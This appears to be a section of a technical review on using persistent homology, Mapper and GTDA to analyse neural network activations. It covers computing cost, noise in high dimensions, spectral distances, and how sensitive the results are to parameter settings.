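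| Detect unfamiliar inputs | Topological uncertainty | activations and weights | none | none with the distance between raw activations and class averages |
| Detect unfamiliar inputs | Mahalanobis scores (Kim and Yoon) | activations | training classes | none known with a topological score |
| Detect unfamiliar inputs | k nearest neighbours | activations | none | none known with a topological score |
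| Detect adversarial images | Persistence diagrams of selected links (Goibert and colleagues) | activations and weights | none, but needs ordinary images | better than the raw link strengths on larger networks |
| Predict an outcome | Mapper neighbourhoods (*MAPLE*) | any numerical predictors | training outcomes | none with nearest neighbours in the main results |

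## Computing cost, high dimension and sensitivity to settings

A nearest-neighbour score needs only the distances between pairs of points. Persistent homology also involves larger groups of points, and the number of these grows much faster than the number of pairs as points are added. Edges between pairs merge separate pieces, triangles fill in loops, and tetrahedra fill in hollow spaces (H2).

| Feature | Simplices that end it | 150 points | 10,000 points |
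|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | pairs | 11,175 | 50 million |
| H1 | triangles | 551,300 | 167 billion |
| H2 | tetrahedra | 20.3 million | 416 trillion |

The distances between 10,000 points take up 200 MB at four bytes each. A list of all the triangles formed by those points would take up 1.3 TB at eight bytes each.

### The standard algorithm

The standard algorithm sorts the simplices by when they appear and builds a matrix with a row and a column for each one. A simplex's column has a 1 in the row of each part of its boundary, so a triangle's column has a 1 for each of its three sides. The algorithm goes through the columns from left to right. If a column's lowest 1 is in the same row as an earlier column's lowest 1, the algorithm adds the earlier column to it, with 1 + 1 = 0. It repeats this until the column is all zeros or its lowest 1 is no longer in the same row as any earlier column's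 lowest 1.

*Worst-Case Examples for the Computation of Persistent Homology* (Çetin and Yalçın, 2026) illustrates this with a single triangle whose corners are 1, 2 and 3.

| Column | Entries at first | Entries at the end | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge 12 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | joins corner 2 to corner 1 |
| edge 13 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | joins corner 3 to the others |
| edge 23 | 2, 3 | none | creates a loop |
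| triangle 123 | 12, 13, 23 | 12, 13, 23 | fills the loop that edge 23 created |

The columns for edges 13 and 23 both have their lowest 1 in row 3. Adding the column for edge 13 to the column for edge 23 leaves 1s in rows 1 and 2, and then adding the column for edge 12 leaves it empty. If a simplex's column is empty after reduction, the simplex creates a feature. Otherwise, it ends the feature created by the simplex whose row contains the column's lowest 1.

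In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of simplices, as *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* (2015) explains. Doubling the number of points gives about eight times as many triangles, and so up to 512 times as many steps for H1. Methods based on fast matrix multiplication reduce the exponent from 3 to 2.376, according to *Sampling real algebraic varieties for topological data analysis* (2018), but doubling the number of points can still require about 140 times as many steps.

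Çetin and Yalçın show that some point clouds reach the cubic worst case, but typical data take far fewer steps. A batch of 150 points has 562,625 points, edges and triangles, and cubing that number gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ steps. At a billion steps a second, one batch would take almost six years, whereas existing software needs less than a second. *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the theoretical bounds are usually too pessimistic because the matrices consist almost entirely of zeros.

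Calculating H0 requires only a minimum spanning tree, not this matrix. Once the pairs of points are sorted by distance, the remaining work grows roughly with the square of the number of points, so an ordinary computer can calculate H0 for a test set of 10,000 inputs. However, single-linkage clustering already provides this information. Zhang, Xiao and Wang (2020), in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes*, note that no known algorithm is as efficient for loops or higher-dimensional holes.

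### Ripser, GPUs and distance cut-offs

Ripser, the program that Datta and colleagues used, gives the same result as the standard algorithm with far less computation. In *Ripser*, Bauer (2019) counts the matrix columns each method processes for 192 points on a sphere, with features up to H2. The standard algorithm processes 56.1 million columns, most of them for tetrahedra. Ripser processes 1.16 million, because it works on the transposed matrix, which needs no columns for tetrahedra, and skips columns that its earlier results show must end up empty.

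Most of those columns need no additions either. In the sphere example, Ripser can directly match all but 3,032 of about 1.14 million triangles with the tetrahedra that fill them in. It also recalculates columns as needed instead of storing them, which saves memory and also proved faster. The table shows its performance on a desktop computer.

| Point cloud | Highest feature | Distance cut-off | Time | Memory |
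|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 points on a sphere | H2 | none | 0.66 s | 116 MB |
| 512 points ("fractal-r") | H2 | none | 5.5 s | 518 MB |
| 2,000 points ("dragon") | H1 | none | 2.4 s | 97 MB |
| 50,000 points on a torus | H2 | 0.15 | 117 s | 8.0 GB |

Another program, Dionysus, took 596 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory for the sphere. A single cloud of 2,000 points is no longer a problem, but processing many of them can still take a long time. Datta and colleagues drew 50,000 batches for each dataset and batch size, and went no higher than 150 images per batch because H1 required too much computation. At 2.4 seconds each, 50,000 batches of 2,000 points would take 33 hours. A thousand batches would take 40 minutes and would probably have been enough for their comparison.

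Zhang and colleagues' GPU version, Ripser++, runs up to 30 times as fast as the original Ripser and can use as little as half the main memory. It loses no accuracy, but the work still grows just as quickly with the number of points. If the running time is proportional to the number of triangles, a program that is 30 times as fast can handle only about three times as many points in the same time.

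More recent GPU work doesn't necessarily help with activations. In *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Persistent Homology for Topological Analysis of Image Data*, Wang, Wagner and colleagues (2026) process large three-dimensional images on which several existing programs run out of memory. Each small cube in such an image touches only a few others, whereas any three activation vectors can form a triangle.

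A distance cut-off ignores all pairs of points further apart than a chosen limit. A set of 50,000 points on a torus has about 21 trillion possible triangles, but a cut-off of 0.15 leaves only around 39 million. Results below the cut-off are exact. Ripser can't detect loops that form above the cut-off, and it can't determine when a loop still open at the cut-off would fill in, so the lifetimes of the largest loops are unknown.

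Each point has a distance to the point furthest from it, and the smallest of these distances is a cut-off that loses no information. At this scale, one point has an edge to every other point, so all loops have filled in and the topology does not change at larger scales. Ripser uses this cut-off by default.

### Landmarks and subsamples

A witness complex builds simplices only among a small set of landmarks, so the number of simplices depends on the number of landmarks. The remaining points serve as witnesses. Roughly, a simplex appears once some witness is close enough to all of its corners. The method can miss small features, and it can also be slow. Graf, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Flood Complex*, found that computing a witness complex with 100 landmarks and a million witnesses took more than 20 minutes.

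Their own alternative, the Flood complex, also uses landmarks, but adds a simplex only when balls around the full set of points cover it. They tested it on clouds of a million points that filled a cube except for either 10 or 20 hollow spaces, and tried to tell the two kinds apart. The Flood complex took 1.1 seconds per cloud and was 98% accurate. A standard method on a random 2% of the points took 1.8 seconds and was 85% accurate, because a subsample can't show features smaller than the gaps between its points.

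This speed depends on having few dimensions. The method divides the space between landmarks into simplices, and the number of simplices can grow as L to the power of d/2 (rounded down) for L landmarks in d dimensions. Graf and colleagues ran their scaling tests in two to five dimensions. With the 512 activations of a ResNet-18, the exponent would be 256.

For activations, the usual choice is therefore to draw a random subsample. This works reasonably well for features of the whole cloud but badly for rare failures. Suppose that a failure group makes up 0.5% of the data, or 50 inputs in a test set of 10,000. The chance that 150 random points include exactly k of them is

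P(k) = C(150, k) × 0.005ᵏ × 0.995¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(150, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from 150. This gives 0.471 for none, 0.355 for one and 0.133 for two. The chance of at least three is therefore 1 − 0.960, or about 4%. Almost half the samples contain no members of the group, and a single member is indistinguishable from an isolated outlier.

Drawing thousands of batches doesn't solve this, because 96% of them have fewer than three members, and the average mostly reflects those batches. A batch would need about 1,260 points to have a 95% chance of including at least three members, and it would have roughly 600 times as many triangles.

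If the right answers are available, sampling only the errors is much better. Suppose the model gets 10% of all inputs wrong, including everything in the failure group. The group then makes up 5% of the errors, and a sample of 150 errors has a 98% chance of including at least three of its members. But this only helps with grouping known errors.

### GTDA and nearest-neighbour search

GTDA avoids the growth in triangles by using a graph that links each input to a few neighbours. The 1.33 million ImageNet photographs form almost 900 billion pairs, but the graph for one comparison of two networks has only 6 million links. Finding the connected pieces after each split takes time proportional to the total number of inputs and links. Liu and colleagues report these times in seconds, measured on a server with 128 processor cores and one GPU.

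| Dataset | Inputs | Lenses | Running the model | Preparing the graph | GTDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 variants | 23,376 | 4 | 18,583 | 21 | 3 |
| Chest X-rays | 112,120 | 16 | 821 | 35 | 26 |
| ImageNet, ResNet and AlexNet | 1,331,167 | 2,000 | 2,379 | 717 | 26,036 |
| ImageNet, VOLO and ResNet | 1,331,167 | 2,000 | 13,426 | 617 | 18,894 |

For the X-rays and gene variants, GTDA took far less time than running the model. The first ImageNet comparison took over seven hours, about 1,000 times as long as the X-ray analysis, with 12 times as many inputs and 125 times as many lenses. The number of classes therefore strongly affects running time, since each class usually adds a lens for every network compared.

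Preparing the graph, which includes the search for nearest neighbours, took about 3% as long as GTDA on the ImageNet comparisons. A nearest-neighbour score for every photograph would require only this step. The score is also easy to compute for one new input at a time. With 50,000 stored vectors of 512 activations, a full search takes about 26 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second. GTDA's times are for mapping a whole dataset, so they are acceptable for an occasional audit but not for checking each input as it arrives.

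### Noise in high dimension

Faster software doesn't help if the distances themselves contain little information about shape. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, show how this happens with a circle of radius 1 in a space of d dimensions. They add independent random noise with a standard deviation of σ to every coordinate. The average squared distance between two noisy points is then

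‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 2dσ²

where xᵢ and xⱼ are their original positions. The first term depends on the circle and stays the same, while the second grows with every added dimension. The table takes the square root of this formula for σ = 0.25.

| Dimensions | Two points from the same place on the circle | Two points from opposite sides | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 2.55 | 1.6 |
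| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.3 |
| 512 | 8.00 | 8.25 | 1.03 |

As the dimension grows, all distances become similar, an effect called concentration. In 512 dimensions, individual distances vary randomly by about 0.25, as much as the difference between neighbouring and opposite points. A distance cut-off then saves little computation, because it tends to keep either nearly all the pairs or hardly any.

The effect of noise on the persistence diagram depends on the dimension. In two dimensions, noise pushes some points into the middle of the circle, so the loop fills in early. In 20 dimensions, the loop forms later because neighbouring points are further apart. In 50, the loop both forms and fills in at larger scales, and is hard to distinguish from the many accidental loops. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 points, Damrich and colleagues could not detect the circle above about 30 dimensions.

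This is consistent with the stability theorems, which limit changes in the diagram according to how far the points move. In 50 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.25 moves a typical point by 0.25 × √50, or about 1.77, which is more than the circle's radius. A change large enough to hide the loop is therefore within the limit.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the diagrams become unreliable when there are few points and the noise has many dimensions. A batch of 150 vectors with 512 activations each has few points and many dimensions, but activations can vary mostly along a small number of directions, which would make the effect milder than in the table. Researchers can test this by placing an artificial loop among real activations, adding realistic variation, and checking whether persistent homology finds it. Without such a test,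 the short H1 lifetimes that Datta and colleagues found don't show that the activations have no loops.

Noise also affects H0 by lengthening most links in the minimum spanning tree. A higher average lifetime may therefore only mean that the activations vary more in many unrelated directions.

### Spectral distances

To deal with distances that are all similar, Damrich and colleagues replace the ordinary distance before running persistent homology. A point's nearest neighbours still tend to come from the same part of the shape, so the method links two points if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours, and measures distance with random walks on this graph.

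One such distance is effective resistance. Let H(i, j) be the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from point i to point j. The basic version is

R(i, j) = (H(i, j) + H(j, i)) / vol(G)

where vol(G) is the sum of the number of links at each point. For two points joined by one link, both walks take one step and vol(G) is 2, so the resistance is 1. If a third point is linked to both, each walk takes two steps on average, vol(G) is 6, and the resistance falls to 4/6. Points are close if many routes connect them. (On large graphs this version mostly reflects how many links each point has, so the researchers use a corrected one.)

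The other recommended measure, diffusion distance, compares where random walks from two points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. A single wrong link across the circle affects both recommended measures less than it affects the shortest path. In the tests, counting links along the shortest path was only modestly better than ordinary distance. Naitzat and colleagues counted links this way for activations, so their method removes the effect of scale but may still be vulnerable to noise.

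On artificial shapes in 50 dimensions, the spectral distances detected the known holes better than other distances in most cases. The exception was a torus, where effective resistance did no better than ordinary distance and diffusion distance did worse, but both did better than the other distances when the researchers sampled the torus more densely. The spectral distances also had the highest scores on six sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, where biologists expect loops because cells go through repeating cycles.

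These results used the best settings for each dataset, though the researchers found that the spectral methods were not very sensitive to them. There is no proof yet that these distances solve the problem. Damrich and colleagues suggest applying them to neural activations but didn't do so, and they tested only loops and hollow spaces. Most of the positive results on activations rely on H0, for which these distances are untested. A neighbour graph also discards the absolute distances that reveal many unfamiliar inputs.

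### Mapper's settings

Mapper takes much less computation than H1, but its output depends on more choices: the lens, the number of intervals, their overlap and the clustering rule. The table shows how much the number of intervals and their overlap can affect the output in the ten-point example, using the same points, lens and clustering limit of 1.2 throughout.

| Error intervals | Nodes | Links | Separate pieces |
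|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.7, 0.6 to 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.34, 0.32 to 0.68, 0.66 to 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 to 0.55, 0.45 to 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the intervals overlap less, no point falls in two of them, so all the links disappear. With two intervals, the failures i and j form a separate piece, while f and g stay connected to the correct answers. From this last graph alone, someone might conclude that the model has one isolated kind of failure and another that gradually merges with normal behaviour, although the two groups of failures are arranged in much the same way.

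With a single continuous lens, and under certain conditions, the Mapper graph approaches the lens's Reeb graph as the data become denser and the intervals narrower. Statistical methods can also choose the intervals in this case. But the Reeb graph depends on the lens, and no theorem establishes which lens reveals failures. Data with hundreds of dimensions are also rarely dense enough for this result to be very informative about a particular graph. *MAPLE* chooses its intervals with a formula, but the formula is designed for accurate predictions rather than a faithful graph.

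GTDA replaces the grid of intervals but has eight settings of its own. The most important are the size at which it stops splitting groups and the amount of overlap. Liu and colleagues start with large values and reduce them until no piece of the network is too big to draw or mixes classes too much. They say choosing good values automatically is still an open problem.

The main findings on the Amazon products held under moderate changes to the settings. The confusion between routers and networking products was visible with a size limit from 100 to 200 and an overlap from 0.5% to 1.5%. However, a user who adjusts the settings until the classes separate can't treat that separation as a discovery about the model.

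A reader of any Mapper study should therefore ask how the researchers chose the settings, and whether they did so before seeing where the errors were. The study should also report how often a failure group reappears under other reasonable settings. One way to measure this is to find the most similar node in each new graph and calculate

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the two sets of inputs. In the example, the group {i, j} has an overlap of 1 with its best match when there are two intervals, and {f, g} has an overlap of 2/3 with {e, f, g}. With the narrow overlap between intervals, both groups fall to 1/2, because their members end up in different nodes.

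The same measure works for random subsamples of the data and for networks trained from different starting points. Low values would mean that the group depends on chance in sampling or training. High values don't prove that the group is useful, since an error lens can produce stable groups by itself.

The remaining check is to fix the group's definition, assign new inputs to it without using their correct answers, and compare the error rates inside and outside the group. Ordinary clusters of the same size should get the same test. If the Mapper group's error rate is no higher than theirs, Mapper's extra settings have not helped find failures.
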